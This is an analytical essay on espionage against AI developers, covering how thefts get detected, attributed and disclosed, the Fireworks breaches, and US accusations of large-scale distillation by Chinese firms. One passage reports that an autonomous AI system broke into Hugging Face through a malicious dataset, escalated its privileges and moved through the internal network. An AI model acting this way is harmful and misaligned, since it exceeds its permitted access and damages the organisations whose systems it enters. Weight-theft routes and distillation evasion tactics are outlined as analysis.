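# Gaps in the Public Record of AI Espionage and the Problem of Attribution

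## What the public record of AI espionage contains

AI espionage is the secret taking of information from companies and researchers who develop artificial intelligence, by a government or for a government's benefit. States have long stolen industrial know-how, and many officials and security specialists believe that states now spy heavily on AI developers. They suspect China most often. The public evidence is thin. Only a handful of cases are documented with names and dates, and in only some of those has anyone made a serious argument that a government was involved.

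Because the public record is thin, readers can underestimate AI espionage by assuming that the known cases are the only ones. They can also overestimate it by treating suspicion as proof and blaming a foreign intelligence service for every break-in at an AI company.

### What there is to steal, and how

The most discussed target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and whoever copies the weights can run the model without having to train it. Training methods may be worth more in the long run, because a copied model goes out of date while good methods help to build the next one. They are also easier to take, since an engineer can remember some of them. Designs for chips and data centres would interest any state that cannot buy the best hardware. A rival government could learn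 from company plans where the industry is heading. Staff communications contain pieces of all this, and an intelligence service could also use them to learn who has access to what and who might be open to an approach.

*Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells of a report by the research organisation RAND, cites 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to misusing existing passwords. The two main routes for theft are network intrusion and insiders.

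Network intrusions often start with something as ordinary as a message. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a survey of Chinese spying on US industry for a Washington think tank, traces one of the best-known break-ins at Google to an employee who clicked a link in a message in 2009. According to US charges from 2021, hackers working with a provincial arm of China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, later took more care, setting up web addresses that looked like those of real companies and inventing senders for their emails.

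An insider is someone who takes information using access that an employer or partner gave them. In Tromblay's account, the simplest kind leaves for a new job and takes the old employer's files. Others stay in their jobs for years and pass material out, and some help outsiders break in, so a single theft can involve both an insider and an outside intruder. After the Google break-in, the company reportedly looked into whether people in its China office had helped.

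### From operation to record

An operation has to pass five steps to become a documented case. It happens, someone detects it, someone attributes it (judges who carried it out and who was responsible), someone discloses it, and someone records it in a court file, an official statement or a database, where other people can find and check it.

Losses compound at each step. Suppose states carry out 100 operations against AI companies and the victims detect 30 of them. If investigators attribute half of those, 15 remain, and if someone discloses a fifth of the 15, 3 remain. Even if reporters and databases catch every disclosure, the public record contains only 3 of the 100 operations.

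These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real rates, so one cannot calculate the number of operations from the number of recorded cases. Three recorded cases imply 100 operations only if 3% of operations reach the public record. The same three cases would imply 200 operations if victims detected 15% instead of 30%, and 50 if they detected 60%.

The public record can also include cases that do not belong there. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordinary criminals break into the same companies 400 times. Victims detect 30% of these break-ins, or 120, and investigators wrongly blame a state for one in twenty of those, or 6. If a fifth of those 6 become public, the record gains about one false case on average. It then holds roughly four "state" operations, more than a quarter of them misattributed, and still lacks 97 of the 100 real ones.

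All five steps together can take many years. In 2018 the US indicted two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security whose campaign had begun in 2006, according to Tromblay. The 2021 charges covered hacking between 2011 and 2018. If thefts from AI companies become public at that pace, some of those committed in 2025 will reach a court in the 2030s, so a low count for the last few years is weak evidence of how many thefts took place.

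People in the field regard disclosure as a weak point. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance, and better sharing of incident reports came second. Some of the paper's contributors work for firms that sell AI security services, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest. The ranking is evidence of what well-placed people fear, but it documents no additional thefts.

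### The known cases

Public cases that involve AI companies, or come close enough to serve as precedents, include these:

- In 2010 Google announced the theft of part of its source code in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, which also targeted several dozen other companies.
- In 2023 a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, which became public only the following year.
- Intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, and Microsoft blamed Russian state hackers for one such breach, which it disclosed in January 2024.
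- In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft over files on the company's AI technology.
- In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported, and IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) added that the Chinese government may have known.
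- In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, a startup that helps other companies run AI models.

US prosecutors charged Ding with two offences. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) is stealing a trade secret, intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality", meaning a body that the government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) is stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, and prosecutors need not show any link to a foreign state.

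The list includes a spying campaign from before the current AI industry existed, a dispute over the use of commercial products, and at least one break-in by criminals. The evidence that a state was involved varies a lot. Tromblay writes without qualification that China stole Google's code in 2010. The evidence given is that investigators, according to *The New York Times*, linked the hackers to Shanghai Jiaotong University and to a vocational school that trains computer scientists for the Chinese military. Tromblay thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence, which seems a fair guess. But a link to a university does not show who ordered the theft, or whether anyone did.

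Attribution stalled at an earlier stage for another campaign from those years, which the security firm McAfee named Night Dragon. It had targeted US oil companies since 2008. Data from at least one company was flowing to China, but the Chinese government's exact role was unknown, so the operation was disclosed and recorded without a settled culprit.

The Hugging Face case shows the risk of guessing who is behind an attack. The company disclosed the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing pipeline. The intruding system then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. An observer could easily have mistaken this for the work of a well-funded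 intelligence service. About a week later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, so anyone who had already recorded the case as state espionage would have had to remove it.

Outsiders were in a poor position to do better because the victim held the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it ran the forensic analysis on its own machines so that none of the attacker's data left the company. This was sensible security, but it meant that everyone else had to rely on the company's summary.

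### Has anyone stolen model weights?

The most authoritative statement on model weight theft comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to produce, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented instances as of December 2025. That wording leaves open the possibility of unconfirmed or undisclosed thefts, and the same passage does not claim that the weights are safe. It warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and notes that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have.

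The Fireworks breaches came later. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor. In early October 2026, somebody used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and on October 24 somebody reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Fireworks published an updated notice on November 9, and three news reports over the next two days gave noticeably different accounts of the breaches.

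*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, says the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. It adds that evidence tied this breach to a cybercriminal group and that Fireworks named no culprit for the later one. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) says the datasets and other AI-related data were taken in the late October breach, and attributes both breaches to cybercriminals. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language report, treats the breaches as one operation by a single profit-seeking gang and lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed.

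These differences affect what goes into a database. Depending on which article the compiler read, the entry records the same events as one incident or two, with the second attributed or not, and with model weights mentioned or not. Information lost at this step is easy to overlook because the case is already public.

The three accounts agree well enough to say that somebody gained unauthorised access to the weights of some customers' half-trained models. It is less clear whether anybody copied them, since neither "affected" nor "accessed" necessarily means copied. The motive seems to have been money. Fireworks placed the breaches in a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig quotes Google's security researchers, who have seen this run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. For thieves of this kind, access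 to half-trained weights is probably incidental.

The statement by Bengio and colleagues needs a modest update, because there is now a public case of intruders reaching model weights. The models were unfinished and belonged to customers of a service company, and the suspects are criminals. No public evidence appears to show that a state has stolen the finished weights of a leading developer's model.

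### Four claims that sound alike

At least four different claims can be made about weight theft: that nobody has stolen weights, that nobody has detected a theft, that nobody has disclosed one, and that nobody has proved a state was behind one. People often treat the lack of a public case as if it settled all of them.

Outsiders cannot rule out that someone has stolen model weights, and the developers may not be able to either, because copying weights leaves the originals in place. Victims and governments may also have detected thefts that they have not disclosed, and one may know of a theft that the other does not. For example, an intelligence agency might learn of a theft through intelligence on the thief, even if the victim never notices it.

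Bengio and colleagues make a claim about whether anyone has disclosed a theft, which is all the public can check. Fireworks has since weakened that claim, but it doesn't affect the claim that nobody has proved a state was behind a theft of weights. That could remain true however many thefts occurred, if the thieves were criminals or if investigators never identified them.

An older episode shows how hard it is to estimate the number of actual break-ins from the number detected. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by China-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations cautioned at the time that the hackers might just have become stealthier. Tromblay also doubts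 that the agreement worked, and points to later indictments, including the 2021 charges over hacking that went on until 2018. The indictments show that the hacking never stopped, but not whether there was less of it. FireEye's figures don't settle that either, because they include only detected break-ins and would have fallen whether the hackers did less or hid it better.

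## Where legal collection ends and espionage begins

The number of AI espionage cases depends on what one counts, as well as on what is detected. The distillation accusations of September 2026, for example, add no entries to a list of network intrusions, one to a list of official accusations, and six to a list of accused companies.

One way to test a definition of espionage is to apply it to different ways of learning from a rival, from innocent to hostile, and ask four questions about each. Is it secret, meaning the holders of the information don't know who is taking it? Is it unauthorised, meaning they haven't agreed to it? Is it illegal under US law? Is it state-run, meaning a government does it or directs someone else to?

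| Way of learning | Secret | Unauthorised | Illegal | State-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published papers | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Systematic state collection and translation of open research | Unnoticed rather than hidden | No | No | Yes |
| Hiring a rival's staff | Usually not | No, since they are free to leave | Not unless they bring secrets | Sometimes, through state recruitment programmes |
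| Buying access under false names | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as computer fraud | Sometimes |
| Distilling a model against its terms of use | Usually | Yes | Unsettled | Not shown so far |
| Copying internal files | Yes | Yes | Usually, as trade secret theft | Sometimes |
| Intruding into a network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

State collection of open research is legal, and it is the only method discussed here that is always state-run. Network intrusion is always illegal, but the Fireworks intruders were probably ordinary criminals.

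Legality is a poor basis for defining espionage because it depends on whose law applies. According to CNA, a US research organisation, Chinese state television in 2023 accused Western countries of stealing "intelligence information" through Capvision, a consultancy with a network of paid experts. Clients elsewhere regard paying an expert for an hour's conversation as ordinary business research.

A definition of espionage that required a state to run the operation would be too narrow. Even the US offence of economic espionage doesn't require that a foreign government ordered the theft.

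Espionage is best defined as taking information secretly and without permission, on a state's orders or to benefit a state. This excludes ordinary hiring and reading papers. False accounts, distillation, copied files and intrusions count only where there is evidence that a state ordered them or that they were meant to benefit one. Without that evidence, they may still be crimes or breaches of contract.

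### Collection without a victim

China's organised reading of foreign science is the best-documented example of state collection that falls outside this definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the system's rules to 1958 and puts its workforce at about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, spread across separate but connected organisations at every level of government. The Chinese term for what they gather, *qingbao*, means both "information" and "intelligence". The figure is not a count of spies, and because it covers all of science and technology, it doesn't show how many people follow AI.

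Researchers publish papers so that people will read them. If an analyst in Beijing reads one, the author loses nothing, no security alarm goes off, and the police have no offence to investigate. Nobody has a reason to file an incident report, so case databases won't record this kind of collection, however much China learns from it.

In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) judged that the main practices by which AI knowledge reached China were not illegal, and that many and possibly most of the transfers went unnoticed outside the country. They worked largely from Chinese documents, which other researchers can check. Those documents are better evidence of how the system works than of any single act of collection. They let Hannas and Chang follow a broad order from China's cabinet through ministries and recruitment calls, but the two usually could not trace a particular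 request to the office that made it.

Some technology transfer is labelled "extralegal", including transfer through technology transfer centres, professional associations and many recruitment schemes. In *managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, Hannas (2023) told the US Congress that nobody can determine whether these transfers are legal "because no one is looking". Hannas, who used to manage open-source collection on China at the CIA, was asking Congress for a new centre to monitor such transfers.

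The line between legal collection and espionage is hardest to draw in recruitment. Hannas reported finding more than a hundred participants in one Chinese recruitment programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, who were supporting China's AI work, although the programme's sponsor had tried to obscure their identities. Some schemes let scientists keep their jobs abroad while sending information to China. A list of participants doesn't show what each scientist sent. Sending general expertise may be no more than consulting, but a scientist who sends an employer's confidential files is an insider stealing for a state.

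### The September 2026 advisory

The fullest official accusation about distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies for signals intelligence, cyber defence and federal investigations. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of targeting versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

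The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 and Moonshot's from mid-2025. They place Alibaba's and MiniMax's activity in late 2025 and StepFun's between late 2025 and early 2026. They also say that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens by mid-2026.

The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers whose systems obscure the user's identity. They used a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

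Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 was out by early 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI. These may be drafting errors, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

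Other evidence supports the main charge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched other records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly strong evidence against the three companies, if one trusts Anthropic's account of its own logs. Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered the campaigns.

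The agencies describe the government's role as "Likely with Chinese government awareness". This means that officials likely knew about the conduct, which is a weaker claim than state direction, where officials order, task or control it. A government can know about conduct it didn't start and doesn't fund, and there are several degrees of responsibility between knowledge and control.

The phrase also doesn't specify when Chinese officials became aware. US officials complained about distillation to Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a reprinted Reuters investigation. That complaint means the Chinese government knew of the allegations by then at the latest, so only earlier knowledge could reveal much about how the campaigns began.

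Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The government documents encouraged distillation but did not instruct companies to distil American models. This suggests that the state did more than know about the technique, but it does not show that the state directed the distillation campaigns. On the public evidence, the campaigns were unauthorised and often deceptive, but nobody has shown that they were state espionage.

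### The Chinese reply and the legal dispute

The Chinese government responded within a day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide, and accused the United States of using security agencies to protect a few companies' commercial interests. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment.

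The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic agrees, noting that developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the US agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. But the agencies mostly object to how the Chinese companies got access, which the ministry barely addresses in its reply. The ministry calls American developers' terms unfair, citing broad geographic restrictions, but this is an argument for changing the terms, not a denial that anyone broke them. It also points out that American companies distil Chinese models, though by its own account China offers those models openly to companies everywhere.

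In private, Chinese officials were apparently more flexible. A US official told Reuters that in Chengdu they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

It is unclear how much of this conduct US law forbids. According to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), an academic paper, the answer depends on how a company got access to the original model and which contracts or statutes limit that access. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts the AI developers describe. It also warns that if every breach of a website's terms were "theft", the word would have no limits. Using false identities is more serious because US computer fraud law could then apply. Other lawyers are less sure about trade secrets.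 Sarah Tishler, a litigator whose comments to *The New York Times* appear on Beck Reed Riden's website, notes that some scholars think distillation violates a 2016 trade secrets statute, but that courts have not explicitly decided the point.

Some records classify conduct as illegal before courts have ruled on it. OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, describes the alleged conduct as "industrial-scale theft" that violates intellectual property rights. Hannas and Chang's older list of illegal transfers would probably also cover distillation that breaches a model's terms, because the list includes breach of contract alongside traditional espionage. A count that combines entries from such sources therefore mixes different kinds of cases.

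### Does a rival's fast progress show theft?

People who lack direct evidence of theft sometimes argue that a company must have taken something because it caught up faster than seems possible with fewer chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released on July 16, 2026, could be used to make this argument. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that the model came close to the leading US systems despite the company's comparatively limited computing resources. Within a week of the release, White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Kratsios may well have had other evidence, but the model's performance alone is weaker evidence of theft than it seems.

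Fast progress is evidence of theft only to the extent that theft makes it more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially puts the chance that a laboratory has stolen a rival's secrets at 20%. If laboratories that steal progress this fast 90% of the time, and other laboratories do 60% of the time, the observer should raise the estimate to only about 27%. If the other laboratories progress this fast just 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 69%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how hard it is to catch up without stealing, which a laboratory can do in several ways.

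A laboratory can make the same discoveries as a rival independently. Hannas and Chang take Chinese technology acquisition seriously, but they consider China's reputation as a copycat overstated. A follower also has an easier job than a pioneer because it knows a result is possible and can avoid some dead ends.

A company can also read what others publish, with the help of a very large state reading service, and hire people who have done the work before. An engineer can lawfully bring years of general experience to a new employer. Moonshot may also have had better hardware than outsiders assumed. Yu mentions allegations that it used Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If the allegations are true, Moonshot broke or evaded trade rules, but the chips would explain some of its progress without any stolen secrets.

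The evidence for distillation is much better than the evidence for any secret theft of weights. The more of China's progress distillation explains, the less is left for stolen weights or hacked research files to explain. If the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, then fast Chinese progress is little evidence that spies have broken into American laboratories, and anyone who also believes in the break-ins needs separate evidence for them.

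Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between US and Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The evidence supports fairly well a more cautious claim by Just Security, a US law and policy site, that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges indicates how much the laboratories took, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result.

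The number of answers collected from a model is a poor guide to their value. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train an Alibaba model further. A small set of well-chosen answers can evidently be useful. But distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so it is unlikely to fully explain a competitor's progress.

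The timing of releases doesn't settle whether the distillation accusations are true either. China's Ministry of Commerce argued in July that American and Chinese releases came too close together for the accusations to be likely (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The short interval is some evidence against them, because collecting a model's answers and training on them takes time. But Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that moves that fast could distil a model and still release its own soon afterwards.

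A better test would be to cut off Chinese developers' access to American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, progress should slow sharply as American developers get better at blocking it. But Washington is tightening chip restrictions at the same time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. It would therefore be hard to tell which cause was behind a slowdown in 2027, unless some companies lose their chips and others lose their access to American models.

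## What it means to say that a state did it

"Likely with Chinese government awareness" describes one possible link between a state and a theft. "China did it" could mean that link or any of several stronger ones. For a network intrusion, it helps to ask separately which machines the attack came through, which people ran it, which organisation they worked for, which government that organisation served, and whether that government ordered the operation. Investigators may be able to answer one of these questions but not the next.

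Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* illustrates the problem with an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, but someone in Greece has taken over that computer. The intruder is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose boss is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, the boss and the officer had dinner. They didn't discuss hacking, but the officer mentioned having problems with some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco.

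Someone who knew all of this could still hesitate to say that Russia did it, because there was no order, and someone who knew only part of it could blame China or Greece. The official US definition of attribution doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it covers two different findings, who carried out an operation and who sponsored it. ODNI's *Cyber Threats to Elections*, a glossary from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines attribution as determining the "perpetrators and/or sponsors" of an operation.

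### Clues, and how to fake them

According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines used in a cyber operation, but they still struggle to identify the people, organisations or states that are legally responsible. Intruders hide their location by passing their traffic through hop points, which are computers they have hijacked or rented. Investigators have to get access to each one in turn, perhaps with a subpoena or a foreign government's help, and the records they need may already be gone.

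Intruders often reuse servers from one operation to the next because it saves money and effort. A server that appears in two break-ins therefore suggests a link between them, but only weakly if several groups use it. The same is true of software. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard academic account of how investigators work, contrasts common hacking tools, which don't identify anyone, with the code of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. A later spying program, Duqu, shared key parts of that code. Since the code wasn't widely available, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both programs. But some suppliers provide the same software to several hacking groups, so shared code can point to a common supplier instead of a common operator.

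Working hours can suggest where the intruders live. When the US indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the group's machines were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan consider such patterns easy to fake, though investigators widely use them as supporting evidence. Even a genuine pattern is imprecise, because Shanghai shares its time zone with Taipei, Singapore and Perth.

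Clues from language are also easy to fake. The security firm Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish-language settings in a spying program called Careto. These suggested that its authors spoke Spanish, but a careful impostor could have planted both.

An intruder's choice of target can hint at a motive. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest a competitor, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency. This clue is less useful when the target is an AI company, because a criminal, a rival laboratory and a government could all want the same model weights.

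The most convincing public evidence tends to come from hackers' mistakes. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used website registration records to trace a hacker's online nickname to a named person. That person had posted photos in an online folder called "office", which showed military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military signals intelligence unit. An impostor could have faked a trail like this, but it would have taken far more work than changing a computer's language setting.

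Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework*, a security firm's account of its own method, advises analysts to expect some planted evidence and to give more weight to patterns that persist across many campaigns. The advice is sensible, but it works better for groups that have been active for years than for new ones.

These clues help analysts group break-ins that look like the work of the same people. The glossary calls such a group an "intrusion set", and labels like APT41 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat") are names for these sets. *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*, from the security firm DomainTools, treats grouping by behaviour as one end of a scale of attribution. Analysts who attribute a break-in to APT41 can attribute it to China only if somebody has separately shown that APT41 works for China. If that judgement was wrong, analysts repeat the mistake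 with every break-in they later add to the group.

### From the intruder to the government

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in. Other analysts combine those findings with what is known about the wider campaign and its political setting, and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then test the explanations and judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, since forensic traces can show how a break-in worked but seldom show who was behind it.

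Intercepted communications and human sources can fill that gap. In 1998 US investigators discovered a huge series of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. They combined the forensic data with intercepts and reports from human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few private companies could do the same, which is why Rid and Buchanan think only states can confidently attribute the most sophisticated operations.

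The uncertainty adds up even if each step looks solid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators are 95% sure which machines an intruder used. If they are right about that, they are 80% sure who the people were, and if right again, 80% sure who employed them. If all of that is right, they are 90% sure which government the employer was serving and, if right about the government, 60% sure that it ordered the break-in. The whole account then has about a 33% chance of being right.

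Investigators don't always have to work through the steps in sequence. An intercepted order could establish a government's role before anyone has found a server. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) calls the belief that analysts must identify the machines first "attribution fixation". Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers often need to know who is to blame more than who carried out the attack, and that they can hold a country responsible for major attacks that come from its territory or its citizens.

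That may be a reasonable basis for diplomacy, but it would be a bad way to count espionage cases because it would make China responsible for thefts by any criminal in China, whether or not officials had heard of them. It is also a mistake to treat a suspect's identity as proof that a state was involved. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who find that Saudi Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. An investigator who finds that a theft from an AI company involved a Chinese engineer or a Chinese server can make the same mistake.

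How far investigators get also depends on the damage. A company may not pay for an expensive investigation if a break-in caused no obvious harm, as when someone quietly copies files. When an insider steals files, the company often knows who took them, but it still has to find out whether a government was behind the theft.

### What "high confidence" means

Governments and security firms often attach a confidence level to an attribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines the three usual levels:

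- **High confidence** means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt that the named party is responsible, and see no viable alternative.
- **Moderate confidence** means that they find the evidence clear and convincing, but alternatives are possible.
- **Low confidence** means that the evidence points to a particular party, but with significant gaps.

These definitions use courtroom language and make confidence sound like a probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets the rules for US intelligence analysts, separates the two. It defines "likely" as 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

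If the September 2026 advisory uses "likely" in line with these percentages, it implies a 20 to 45% chance that the Chinese government was not aware of the distillation campaigns. It isn't certain that the advisory uses the word this way, because the rules apply to the NSA but not to CISA.

The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, reported that intelligence agencies agreed on the three confidence labels but not on the criteria for using them. All of them emphasised the quality of the sources, and some also considered how many assumptions an analyst had made or whether somebody might be deceiving the analyst. Most reports seemed to end up at "moderate" by default, in which case the label carries little information.

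Sophos' *Confidence Assessment*, a security firm's explanation of its own terms, warns that even a "high confidence" judgement is not a fact and can be wrong. The label's meaning also depends on which question it applies to. An agency can be highly confident that a known group broke into a laboratory and moderately confident that the group works for an intelligence service, yet have no idea whether the service asked for that laboratory's files.

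Governments rarely tell the public how sure they are when they attribute a cyber operation. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 public attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, and found that only a few included a confidence level or likelihood.

### Grades of state involvement

Healey also proposed a scale of ten grades of state involvement, from governments that try to stop an attack to governments that carry it out. The last column of this table compares the grades with international law, which sometimes differs from ordinary speech on whether a state did it.

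| Healey's grade | What the government does | Is the act legally the state's? |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but can't | No |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and won't act | No, though the inaction may itself be unlawful |
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders to attack | Usually not |
| State-shaped | Gives the outsiders some support | Usually not |
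| State-coordinated | Suggests details of the operation to them | Depends on how much control it has |
| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf | Yes |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of its own forces, which attack without permission | Usually yes |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Yes |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders together | Yes |

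State direction covers the state-ordered, state-executed and state-integrated grades, and some state-coordinated attacks. If the distillation advisory is right about the Chinese government's awareness, the government belongs at "state-ignored" or higher. The scale's terms never came into common use. TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a blog post published nine months after Healey's paper, recommended the scale but noted that nobody seemed to be using its terms.

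In *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), Tim Maurer examines the relationship between a state and its hackers rather than individual attacks. Under what Maurer calls delegation, the state closely controls a contractor. Under orchestration, it supports a group that shares its aims, without giving specific instructions. Under sanctioning, it knowingly lets hackers operate from its territory because it benefits or doesn't care enough to stop them. The same hackers can move between these arrangements, so a group's relationship with its government in 2018 does not reliably show who ordered a theft in 2026.

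The legal tests are narrower. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the actions of its own agencies, even when they exceed their authority. It is responsible for the actions of private hackers mainly if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Canada applies the same test in its official statement on cyber operations, which appears in a collection by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE. Canada also distinguishes legal attribution from technically identifying the hackers and from publicly denouncing them.

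Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the Contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. It found that this support did not make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses, because the "effective control" test required proof that it had directed or enforced those particular acts, and there was none. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, meaning that the state helped to plan the group's operations as well as paying for them. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt this looser test for state responsibility.

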